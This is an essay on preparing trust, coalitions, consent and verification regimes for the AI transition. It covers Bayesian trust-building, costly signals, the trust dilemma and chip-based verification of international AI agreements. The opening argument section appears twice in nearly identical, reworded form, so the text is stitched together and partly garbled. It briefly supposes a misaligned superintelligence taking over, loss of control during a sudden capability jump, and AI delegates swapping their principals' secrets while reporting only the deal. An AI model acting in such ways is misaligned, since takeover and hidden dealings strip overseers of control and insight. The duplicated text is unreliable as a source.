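# Trust, legitimacy and relationships as preparation for the AI transition

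## The argument and the two objections it must meet

Social preparation for the AI transition means building trust, relationships, coalitions and public consent before anyone needs them. The transition is the passage from today's AI to systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Some researchers expect it to include an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and technical progress speeds up sharply. People who take that prospect seriously have written a good deal about what humanity should work out beforehand, from the rights of digital minds to the ownership of asteroids. They seem to have written less about who will need working relationships with whom.

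The case for social preparation starts from the possibility that technology will advance faster than people and institutions can respond. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, think that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they ask the reader to imagine that the technical change of 1925 to 2025 had happened on the same dates, but that everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments, negotiators and voters would have had about a tenth of the usual waking hours to respond.

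An obvious answer is that AI advisors, meaning systems that give better analysis and advice on policy and strategy than human experts, could do much of the thinking that tired people have no time for. If such advisors are coming, it is fair to ask why anyone should prepare now.

### The sceptic's dilemma

MacAskill and Moorhouse state this doubt as a dilemma. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will be either aligned, meaning it pursues the aims people intended it to have, or misaligned. If it is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and a treaty on asteroid mining will no longer matter. If it is aligned, it can write the treaty and handle everything else on the list. Either way, the only preparation worth doing is the technical work of alignment.

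They concede much of this. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today helps patients only until the new methods arrive. After that, AI will produce far more than the chemist did. They would leave most work on nanotechnology for later for similar reasons.

MacAskill and Moorhouse deny that every task resembles the search for drugs. Some dangers come too early for superintelligence to help. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the wiser AI that followed. Some precedents are also set early and last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood nearly unchanged for almost sixty years. These replies support early research and regulation as much as early relationships, but a few of their other replies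 are entirely social.

One concerns treaties and institutions, which take years to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily shorten those years by much, though they mostly assert this rather than show it. Negotiation is partly analysis (drafting, modelling, finding a text that both sides can sign), and AI ought to make that part much shorter. The time left then depends on the other parts, a pattern engineers know as Amdahl's law, in which the stages of a process that don't speed up limit how much time is saved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models wrote code so quickly that human review became the constraint. A hypothetical treaty might take three years, half of it spent on analysis and half on waiting for ministers, legislatures and generals to be persuaded.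 If AI does the analysis a hundred times faster, those eighteen months shrink to less than a week, but the other eighteen remain. The even split is invented, and the argument depends on what the true split is.

Terms of office cause delays that are harder to shorten. Politicians normally hold office for years, chief executives often serve about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or years more. So when superintelligence arrives, the people in charge may well be those whom voters and boards chose before knowing what the job would involve. An advisor can't speed up an electoral calendar, though a legislature could by changing the law. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that action now can affect whether responsible people hold power at the decisive time.

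Officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials instead choose their advisors to a significant degree by personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. Making an advisor more capable does not by itself change that habit. The habit might even favour AI, since an official who has used the same system every day for three years may come to treat it like a personal acquaintance. Experiments can measure how far people trust AI advice.

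MacAskill and Moorhouse also provide some of the strongest support for the opposing view. In the same paper, they imagine AI diplomats brokering agreements that rivals fail to reach today because they lack time, bandwidth or shared information. Two AI delegates could show each other their principals' secrets, settle the terms, report only the deal and forget the rest. A huge workforce of AI brokers and matchmakers could create relationships and communities that would otherwise never form. If they are right, a fair amount of what looks like a slow social process is really search and paperwork that people will stop doing themselves, just as they will stop picking drug candidates by hand.

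### Two objections

The obsolescence objection is the general form of the dilemma's second branch, that work done now is wasted because later AI will do it better and faster. *Which questions can't we punt* (that is, postpone), by researchers at Forethought, argues this forcefully about their own kind of work. One of its examples is the question of how to divide the galaxies between claimants and enforce the result. Later analysts will have vastly more labour to call on than anyone designing such a scheme today, and a much better view of the world in which it would apply. The researchers think this could make research done now worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before the extra capacity arrives. They date that arrival to when capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times today's, which they put at five years away, with a range of one and a half to fifteen, in what they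 call an eyeballed guess.

A commenter beneath the essay worked out how big the discount ought to be. Suppose that an extra hour on a question is worth less the more hours people have already put in, in inverse proportion. If AI later does a hundred times as much work on the question, an hour spent today keeps about a hundredth of its value. Write *V* for what the hour is worth if no such help comes, and *p* for the chance that it does come. The expected value of the hour is then

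$$(1-p)V + p\,\frac{V}{100}$$

At *p* = 0.5 this gives about half of *V*, and at *p* = 0.9 about a tenth. Halving a topic's value rarely settles what a particular person should work on, because topics differ by more than that anyway, but dividing it by ten often does. The disagreement is therefore about how high *p* can go, and the essay argues that it can plausibly exceed 0.9. It suggests that someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon.

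The commenter thought 90 per cent would be hard to reach, for three reasons. Outsiders may not have access to the best tools. AI may become superb at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. And people may need the analysis earlier than expected, because ideas have to circulate before anyone acts on them. This last reason concerns a social delay, although the argument is otherwise about purely intellectual work. For example, even a perfect answer would come too late a week before a vote if forty legislators needed more time to get used to it.

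How quickly *p* rises depends partly on how much research AI already does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any measured area. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Claude models also did the grading, on about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic sampled from its July records. Leading a quarter of one laboratory's research is quite different from leading a negotiation, but given these figures it would be rash to rely on the far end of the Forethought range.

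The no-feedback objection is separate and would hold even if AI never improved again. Nobody can check preparation for an unprecedented situation until the situation arrives, so its errors go uncorrected. For example, if a lawyer drafts a legal code for coexistence between humans and superintelligent agents, no court will apply it and no agent will look for its loopholes. As the Forethought researchers point out, it is also hard to say whether such a code will ever matter. In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a staff member who used to do empirical research describes sometimes missing its "more immediate feedback from reality", and worrying that colleagues with unusual and highly correlated views have become a bit of an echo chamber. I think the two worries are connected, since people who get no results to guide them have mostly each other's agreement to rely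 on.

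## The argument and the two objections it must meet

Social preparation for the AI transition means building trust, relationships, coalitions and public consent before anyone needs them. The transition is the passage from today's AI to systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Some researchers expect it to include an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and technical progress speeds up sharply. People who take that prospect seriously have written a good deal about what humanity should work out beforehand, from the rights of digital minds to the ownership of asteroids. They seem to have written less about which people will need working relationships with each other.

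The case for social preparation starts from the possibility that technological change could outpace people's ability to respond to it. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, think that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they ask the reader to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 with all the same technical change, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The inventions would arrive on schedule, but parliaments, negotiators and voters would have about a tenth of the usual waking hours to respond to them.

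An obvious objection is that AI advisors, meaning systems that give better analysis and advice on policy and strategy than human experts, could do much of the thinking that people had no time for. If such advisors are coming, it is fair to ask why anyone should prepare now.

### The sceptic's dilemma

MacAskill and Moorhouse state this doubt as a dilemma. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will be either aligned, so that it pursues the aims people meant it to have, or misaligned. If it is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and a treaty on asteroid mining will no longer matter. If it is aligned, it can write the treaty itself and deal with everything else on the list. Either way, the only preparation worth doing is the technical work of alignment.

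They concede much of this. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today helps patients only until the new methods arrive, because the machines' output will then far exceed the chemist's. They see limited value in early work on nanotechnology for similar reasons.

They deny that every task resembles the search for drugs. Some dangers come too early for superintelligence to help. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable AI that followed. Some precedents are also set early and last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. These replies support early research and regulation as much as early relationships. Other replies are more clearly social.

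One concerns treaties and institutions, which can take years to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily shorten those years by much, though they assert this more than they show it. Negotiation is partly analysis (drafting, modelling, finding a text both sides can sign), and AI ought to shorten that part a great deal. But when one stage of a process gets faster, the stages that did not speed up limit how much time is saved, a pattern engineers know as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote so much code that human review of it became the constraint. A treaty might take three years, half of it analysis and half of it waiting for ministers, legislatures and generals to agree. If AI did the analysis a hundred times faster, that half would shrink from eighteen months to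 less than a week, but the other eighteen months would remain. The even split is invented, and the time saved depends heavily on the true split.

Terms of office cause a more rigid delay. Politicians normally hold office for years, chief executives often for about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or years more. So when superintelligence arrives, the people in charge may well be those whom voters and boards chose before knowing what the job would be. An advisor can't speed up an electoral calendar, though a legislature could by changing the law. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that action now can affect whether responsible people hold power at the decisive time.

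Officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials choose their advisors to a significant degree by personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. Making an advisor more capable does not by itself change that habit. The habit might even favour AI eventually, since an official who has used the same system every day for three years may come to prefer it to an expert they don't know. Experiments can measure how far people trust AI advice.

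MacAskill and Moorhouse also provide some of the best support for the other side. In the same paper, they imagine AI diplomats brokering agreements that rivals fail to reach today because of transaction costs, limited bandwidth or private information. Two AI delegates could exchange their principals' secrets, settle the terms, output only the deal and forget the rest. A huge workforce of AI brokers and matchmakers could help create relationships and communities that would otherwise never form. If they are right, a fair amount of what look like slow social processes is really search and paperwork, and will become as obsolete as picking drug candidates by hand.

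### Obsolescence and the lack of feedback

The obsolescence objection, a general form of the "aligned" branch of the dilemma, is that work done now is wasted because later AI will do it better and faster. In *Which questions can't we punt* (that is, postpone), researchers at Forethought argue strongly that this applies to their own field. One of their examples is how to split up the galaxies and enforce the allocation. Later analysts will have vastly more labour to call on than anyone designing such a scheme today, and a much better view of the world in which it would apply. The researchers think this could make research done now worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before the extra capacity arrives. They expect that to happen shortly after capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times today's. Their "eyeballed" guess is five years from now, with a range of one and a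 half to fifteen.

A commenter beneath the essay worked out how big the discount ought to be. Suppose that an extra hour on a question is worth less the more hours people put into it overall, in inverse proportion. If AI later does a hundred times as much work on the question, an hour spent today keeps about a hundredth of its value. Write *V* for what the hour is worth if no such help comes, and *p* for the chance that it does come. The expected value of the hour is then

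$$(1-p)V + p\,\frac{V}{100}$$

At *p* = 0.5 this gives about half of *V*, and at *p* = 0.9 about a tenth. Halving a topic's value need not change what a particular person should work on, because topics often differ by more than that. Dividing it by ten is a much stronger reason to switch. The disagreement is therefore about how high *p* can go, and the essay argues that it can quite plausibly exceed 0.9. In its analogy, people living before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon.

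The commenter gave three reasons for thinking 90 per cent hard to exceed. Outsiders may not have access to the best tools. AI may become superb at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. People may also need the analysis earlier than expected, because ideas have to circulate before anyone acts on them. This last reason concerns a social delay, although the argument is about purely intellectual work. For example, even a perfect answer that appears a week before a vote is too late if forty legislators need more time to get used to it.

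How quickly *p* rises depends partly on how much research AI already does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Raj (2026) explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and that it does not yet work fully autonomously in any measured area. Claude models also graded the tasks, about 15,000 of which Anthropic sampled from its July records, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a quarter of one laboratory's research is not the same as leading a negotiation, but these figures make it rash to count on the full fifteen years.

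The no-feedback objection would hold even if AI never improved on human research. Nobody can check preparation for an unprecedented situation until the situation arrives, so its errors go uncorrected. For example, if a lawyer drafts a legal code for coexistence between humans and superintelligent agents, no court will apply it and no agent will look for its loopholes. As the Forethought researchers point out, it is also hard to say whether such a code will ever matter. In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a staff member who used to do empirical research sometimes misses its "more immediate feedback from reality", and also worries that colleagues with unusual and highly correlated views have become a bit of an echo chamber. The two worries are probably connected, because people who can't test their ideas against results have little to rely on except each other's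 agreement.

### What social preparation builds

Trust between rivals is one party's estimate that another will keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it. The estimate can be wrong, and it has little to do with liking the other party. The no-feedback objection applies to trust only in part. A diplomat finds out within weeks whether the other side returned a call and kept a small promise, which is more feedback than the lawyer with the legal code ever gets. But small promises are easy to keep on ordinary days. The real test comes when the other side would gain a lot by cheating, and that may be the situation the diplomat was preparing for.

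Some trust develops because people need one another's help. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee recalls that office life used to run on small favours, such as help with a script, each of which created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee sees each request to it as a lost chance for people to work together. One engineer's remark about scripts is weak evidence in an argument about diplomacy, but it suggests how AI help could improve the work while weakening relationships.

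A trusted channel is a line of communication between rivals that both sides will use, and believe, in a crisis. Technicians can install a telephone in an afternoon, but it is useless if the official at either end has orders not to answer or assumes the other is lying.

A coalition is a group of separate organisations or people who have agreed to act together for a stated aim. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one for machine-learning researchers, a "union of concerned computer scientists" whose members would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain lines. The union would lose most of its power once AI had automated machine-learning research. An AI advisor could then write it a better charter, but companies and governments would have little need for its members' labour. *Which questions can't we punt* strongly favours postponing work in general, but makes an exception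 for building coalitions. The Forethought researchers expect that coalitions formed early may well persist some way into the transition, and they warn against assuming that everyone will be quick to defer to AI on strategy.

A decision is legitimate when the people it binds accept that whoever made it had the right to do so. Public consent is narrower. It is the acceptance of a particular policy by the people who bear its burdens or risks. Residents of a town can accept that the national government has the right to route a motorway and still try to block its construction. Good advice does not directly help to secure either legitimacy or consent. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, a short piece that came out of a retreat session on which questions need answers soon, distinguishes questions that AI can answer well and safely from questions that humans ought to answer for themselves.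 A correct answer from an AI does not settle a question of the second kind.

Management researchers have encountered a milder form of the same difficulty. An article from the Rotman School of Management at the University of Toronto compares human and AI strategists inside firms. Human strategists share language and norms with the managers who must carry out a plan, so they can use stories and empathy to win those managers over and build a coalition around the plan. AI has to rely on data and formal argument, which work where outcomes are easy to measure but work badly where success depends on tacit knowledge and relationships. According to the article, a strategy that wins no agreement will not be carried out effectively. The argument is weakest in assuming that AI persuades only by logic, an empirical claim that may not stay true.

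### Slow, personal and early

Arguments for social preparation tend to conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that trust, legitimacy and relationships are slow to build. The second is that they belong to particular people or institutions, who cannot hand them over. The third is that some of them must exist before anyone knows who will win.

A peace treaty can take years to negotiate, but it is neither personal nor early, because it binds governments whose members had no part in the talks and is concluded after the war, when everyone knows who won. Trust between two negotiators is personal, since neither can pass it on to a successor, but it may form during one very bad night together, whoever is ahead at the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a bargain in which the United States and China each promise to share the benefits if they reach superintelligence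 first. That bargain has to come early, because both sides have reason to sign only while either might still lose, but it could in principle take effect with a signature and pass to later governments.

AI threatens these claims in different ways. The claim that an asset is slow to build is the most exposed. If AI diplomats and brokers do what MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, an asset worth starting early only because it takes ten years to build may come to take one. Starting early still makes sense wherever the remaining delay is longer than the warning anyone gets. The claim that relationships are personal survives, because faster negotiation does not transfer a relationship from one person to another. But the asset is lost if its holder retires, loses an election or falls out of favour. A bargain that depends on not knowing who will win cannot wait for better advice, because the progress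 that improves the advice also reveals the winner. Its weakness is enforcement, since it needs some means of holding the winner to a promise to share power.

No published work seems to set out this whole comparison with intellectual work. The dilemma, the time lags and the early bargain come from MacAskill and Moorhouse. The nearest thing to the comparison itself is a remark by another reader of *Which questions can't we punt*, who calls futurist strategy "about as cognitive as things get" and contrasts it with preparation that has unavoidable lead times, such as biological monitoring and coalition building. The separation of the three claims is a reconstruction, and so is one addition to the commenter's formula. A research paper will still be in the archive in ten years, even if its premises have dated. A coalition may not exist. Write *s* for the chance that an asset survives until someone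 needs it, and its expected value becomes

$$s\left[(1-p)V + p\,\frac{V}{100}\right]$$

Some made-up numbers illustrate the effect of the extra term. A research paper that is certain to survive but has a 90 per cent chance of being made redundant by AI is worth about 0.11*V*. A coalition with the same *V*, a 20 per cent chance of being replaceable by AI and a 30 per cent chance of surviving is worth about 0.24*V*, roughly twice as much. If its chance of surviving is only 10 per cent, it is worth 0.08*V*, and its founders would have done better to write the paper. The case for building trust and consent now therefore depends on their chance of surviving as well as on AI being unable to supply them.

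Nobody can look up *s* or *p* for the AI transition, but we can examine past and present cases in which people built trust, channels, coalitions or consent before a need they could not foresee in detail. Three questions apply to each case. Did the preparation last until someone needed it? Could its builders tell, while building it, that it was working? Could an AI have supplied it later, in the time left and in a form the other people involved would have accepted?

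## How trust between rivals builds up, and what verification can replace

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines one state's trust in another as its estimate of how likely the other is to prefer returning cooperation to exploiting it. A government cannot observe this preference directly, so it raises or lowers its estimate as it watches how the other state behaves. How long this takes directly affects whether anyone needs to start building trust early.

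Some invented numbers illustrate the process. A government puts the chance that its rival is reliable at 0.2. Once a year, its monitors check whether the rival is keeping an agreement. They would see a reliable rival comply in 95 per cent of rounds, with accidents and false alarms accounting for the rest. They would see an unreliable rival comply in 50 per cent, because it sometimes behaves and sometimes cheats without getting caught. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the estimate *t* after *n* clean rounds:

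$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.50}\right)^{n}$$

Each clean round multiplies the odds by 1.9. The estimate climbs from 0.2 to 0.32, 0.47, 0.63, 0.77 and then 0.86, so a government that will sign nothing important below 0.8 has to wait for five clean rounds. A single apparent breach after that divides the odds by ten and drops the estimate to about 0.38. The rival then needs three more clean rounds to get back above 0.8. At these error rates, even a reliable state has a 23 per cent chance of at least one apparent breach in five rounds.

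Better monitoring builds trust much faster. If monitors catch more of the cheating, so that an unreliable rival seems to comply in only 20 per cent of rounds, each clean round multiplies the odds that the rival is reliable by 4.75, and two clean rounds are enough (0.85). With yearly rounds, that takes two years instead of five.

All of this assumes that an unreliable rival sometimes cheats while the monitors are watching. It may instead comply when little is at stake and cheat only when it has a lot to gain. The monitors would then see reliable and unreliable rivals comply equally often, so even after fifty years of observed compliance, the government's estimate of what its rival would do when the stakes are high would still be 0.2.

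### Costly signals

A state can give its rivals evidence that it isn't hostile by sending a costly signal, an action that a hostile state would be unwilling to take because it would lose too much. For example, disbanding the tank divisions needed for an invasion is a much greater sacrifice for a government that plans to invade than for one that doesn't. Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose often unilateral steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers not to fear the Soviet Union.

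An earlier article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), showed that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. But if the stakes are too low, a hostile state will also cooperate, to set up a larger betrayal later. If they are too high, a peaceful state won't take the risk.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) turned Kydd's model into a laboratory game. They recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and paired them at random for two rounds. Each player knew whether they were "benign" or "hostile", but knew only the odds for their partner. In the second round, a benign player earned a dollar if both cooperated, 67 cents for defecting when the partner cooperated, 33 cents if both defected, and nothing for cooperating when the partner defected. For hostile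 players the top two payments were swapped, so they did best by defecting. The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by a factor *α*, which ranged from 0.2 to 2.

These payments determine which values of *α* make first-round cooperation informative. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round loses a third of *α* dollars, in return for a chance to cheat a benign partner later and gain an extra 67 cents. With *t* as the chance that the partner is benign, the disguise stops paying once *α* reaches 2*t*. A benign player, for their part, will cooperate only while *α* is not too large. For *t* below one half, the workable range is

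$$2t \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

The range runs from 0.67 to 2 at *t* = 1/3, from 0.40 to 0.67 at *t* = 0.2, and only from 0.10 to 0.11 at *t* = 0.05. It never closes completely, which is consistent with Kydd's claim that genuine security seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. But two governments that deeply distrust each other would have to set the stakes of their first deal very precisely, without knowing each other's payoffs.

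The players behaved roughly as Kydd's theory predicts, but less successfully. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, and their partners inferred more from signals sent at higher stakes. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But when the initial chance of a benign partner was one in three, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from foreign ministers, but Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so the shortfall is hard to dismiss.

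Voters may be harder to reassure than students. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that people took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted its friendly ones. A president who came to trust a rival would then have to defend that judgement to voters who had drawn a different conclusion from the same events.

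Common advice for building trust is to start with small steps. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, such as crisis hotlines, shared incident reports and joint exercises. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) see an advantage in the fact that such measures can start small and grow into formal rules. Small steps such as the new US–China AI dialogue can prevent accidents and give officials practice in dealing with each other. But they are poor evidence of what a rival would do if superintelligence were within reach, because even a hostile government has good reason to answer a hotline.

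An AI advisor could shorten parts of this process. It could estimate a rival's payoffs from budgets, deployments and speeches, and suggest a first deal with stakes inside the workable range. It could also go through far more sensor data and shipping records than human analysts can, which might reduce how often an unreliable rival appears to comply from 50 per cent towards 20 per cent.

AI would have more trouble creating situations in which a government could gain by cheating. One inspection in a month when somebody has a reason to cheat is stronger evidence of trustworthiness than ten in a month when nobody does. A government can create such a situation by lowering its guard first, as Gorbachev did, but the signal is believable only because the government risks betrayal. If an AI found a completely safe concession, making it would therefore prove very little. Five yearly rounds also take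 as long as a hundredfold increase in today's capacity for strategic research, by the Forethought researchers' central guess.

### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma than to the prisoner's dilemma many people picture. In a trust dilemma, both sides like mutual restraint best, but each should defect if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

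They reach this conclusion by accepting the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and working out what else would follow. On that assumption, even a government that won the race could regret entering it. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An advantage that large would probably require a very sudden jump in capability, which is when people are most likely to lose control of the system. Whoever did control it would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

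Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with a table of payoffs. Mutual restraint gives each side 10 and a race gives each side 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table has those last two payoffs swapped, which would remove the dilemma, but the text leaves no doubt about what they meant.) A state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at *t* can expect 10*t* from restraint and 2*t* + (1 − *t*) from racing. Restraint is better once *t* exceeds one ninth, or about 0.11. In general the threshold is

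$$t^{*} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

where *a* is what restraint gains over racing if the rival also holds back (here 8), and *b* is what restraint loses if the rival races (here 1). The more disastrous a race would be for everyone, the smaller *b* becomes, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on *b*. By their own account, a security-minded state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to it. If a government considers that outcome much worse than a race, and scores it at −31 instead of 0, *b* rises to 32 and the threshold to 0.8. The government in the worked example started with an estimate of 0.2, so it could have cooperated immediately at the lower threshold but has to wait five years at the higher one. Much of the disagreement between people who would race and people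 who would negotiate seems to be about the value of *b*, which neither side can measure.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that would choose to race. It believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system, which it considers equally bad. If verification convinced this government that the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent, it would stop for the same reason, even if it liked China no better and cared no more about humanity.

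### What verification would take to build

Verification makes cheating visible, so the cheater gains little because the other side will respond. But once monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, even an unreliable rival complies, and its clean record no longer indicates how it would behave unwatched. This trade-off is worthwhile for most purposes, since a government that only wants its rival to stop training large models doesn't need to know why it stopped. If the monitoring ever ends, though, the two sides will still lack the trust that verification replaced.

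Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests did not depend on the tester's cooperation, because an explosion shakes the ground. AI training has no equivalent signal that would reveal a well-hidden site. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) nonetheless recommends checking computing hardware, because frontier AI needs enormous amounts of it (doubling about every six months over the past decade) and large installations are hard to hide. The concentrated supply chain also helps. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps in making advanced AI chips, whereas each of the nuclear industry's controlled goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

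*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a country's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that it has no undeclared ones. Both require accounting for the chips. Countries would report where their AI chips are, inspectors would count a random sample, and cameras would show whether any left the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that new chips are easier to account for, because fewer than twenty factories make the advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has a central record of them.

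Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is being used for. One way is for the data centre to log its work and let inspectors re-run parts of the log on computers both sides trust. If the confirmed work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too little time is left for a forbidden training run.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper, proposes a way to check an AI data centre's logs of its work. Inspectors record a timestamped hash of all traffic in and out of the data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal it. The operator must later show that the work it declared matches the recorded hashes. This catches false declarations, but deciding whether the declared work was allowed takes a separate check.

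A cruder method is to limit the cable connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. Such sets can run models to answer users' questions, but they are of little use for a large training run spread over many sets.

The remaining proposals rely on people. Inspectors could interview staff, who could also report violations through protected whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple and say they have strong precedents, but are unsure how well they would work, since a government might need only a few loyal accomplices to commit a violation.

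The estimates of how soon each measure could be ready vary widely.

| Measure | Time to build | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Available now | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement | Baker and colleagues |
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure devices fitted beside existing chips | One to two years, plus a year to make and install them | Scher and Thiergart |
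| Secure functions inside new chips | At least two years, plus more than a year to replace most older chips | Scher and Thiergart |
| International agency and chip agreement | Years or decades | Belfield |

Scher and Thiergart call their figures rough and assume strong political will worldwide, comparable to the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In November 2024 they allowed two years for secure chips, a period that would be nearly over if a determined effort had started then. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, still rates ordinary inspections as deployable and repeats an earlier judgement that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of chips, are not yet feasible. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world lacks the tools to pace frontier AI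 deliberately. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, quotes the letter.

In the worked example, better monitoring cut the wait from five yearly rounds to two. But if the equipment takes two years to build and nobody checks anything in the meantime, the total wait is four years. If inspectors instead start now with crude methods and switch to the better equipment when it is ready, two crude rounds and one good one bring the estimate to 0.81. That is high enough for the government, so the wait is three years. Even poor inspections are therefore worth starting early, provided that the rival has something to gain by cheating on them.

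### The trust that inspectors need

The verification measures that are ready now are the most intrusive. An inspector who counts chips also learns where they are, and a government that fears an attack on its data centres may not want a rival to know that. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the state that allows it. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare largely because of this problem.

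Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about the trade-off for superintelligence because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful, because Anthropic sells Claude to the public and also uses it for much of its research on better AI, so inspectors would have to look inside an ordinary business.

Much of the technical work aims to make inspection less intrusive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could come close to it. A device that reports only "compliant" or "not compliant" is easier to admit than a foreign engineer, but both sides would still have to trust how it was made. Baker and colleagues want both sides to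 vet such equipment thoroughly, since a hidden flaw could let the owner fake the results or let the inspector steal the model. Scher and Thiergart call even a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

So some trust has to come first, though much less than the agreement would need without verification. The host must believe that the inspectors are not mainly spies or target-spotters, that its own inspectors will get the same access in return, and that the other side will respond sensibly to a false alarm. With fifty sites and the 5 per cent error rate from the worked example, a completely honest country would set off two or three false alarms a year, and the two sides would have to talk about each one.

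AI could probably speed up the engineering of verification tools by designing sensors, searching for flaws in them and simulating ways of cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust could even act as the inspector, examining a model and disclosing only the answer to an agreed question. They say this needs favourable developments in AI, and each side would also have to accept that the other had not tampered with the system. But progress in AI also makes checking harder, because better algorithms would let a cheat use fewer chips, and new training methods would let it spread them over many sites.

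The political part may not always be slow. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. A comparable shock from AI might lead rivals to admit inspectors within months. The inspectors would have to use whatever tools already existed, so there is reason to build and test the equipment beforehand, even if nobody will agree to use it yet.

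### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

Verification is less helpful for the promise that MacAskill and Moorhouse would like the United States and China to exchange, that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. An example with illustrative numbers shows the bargain's appeal. A country gives itself a 20 per cent chance of winning and expects the winner to hold all the power. It can take that gamble or agree to a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power. Its expected share of power is the same either way.

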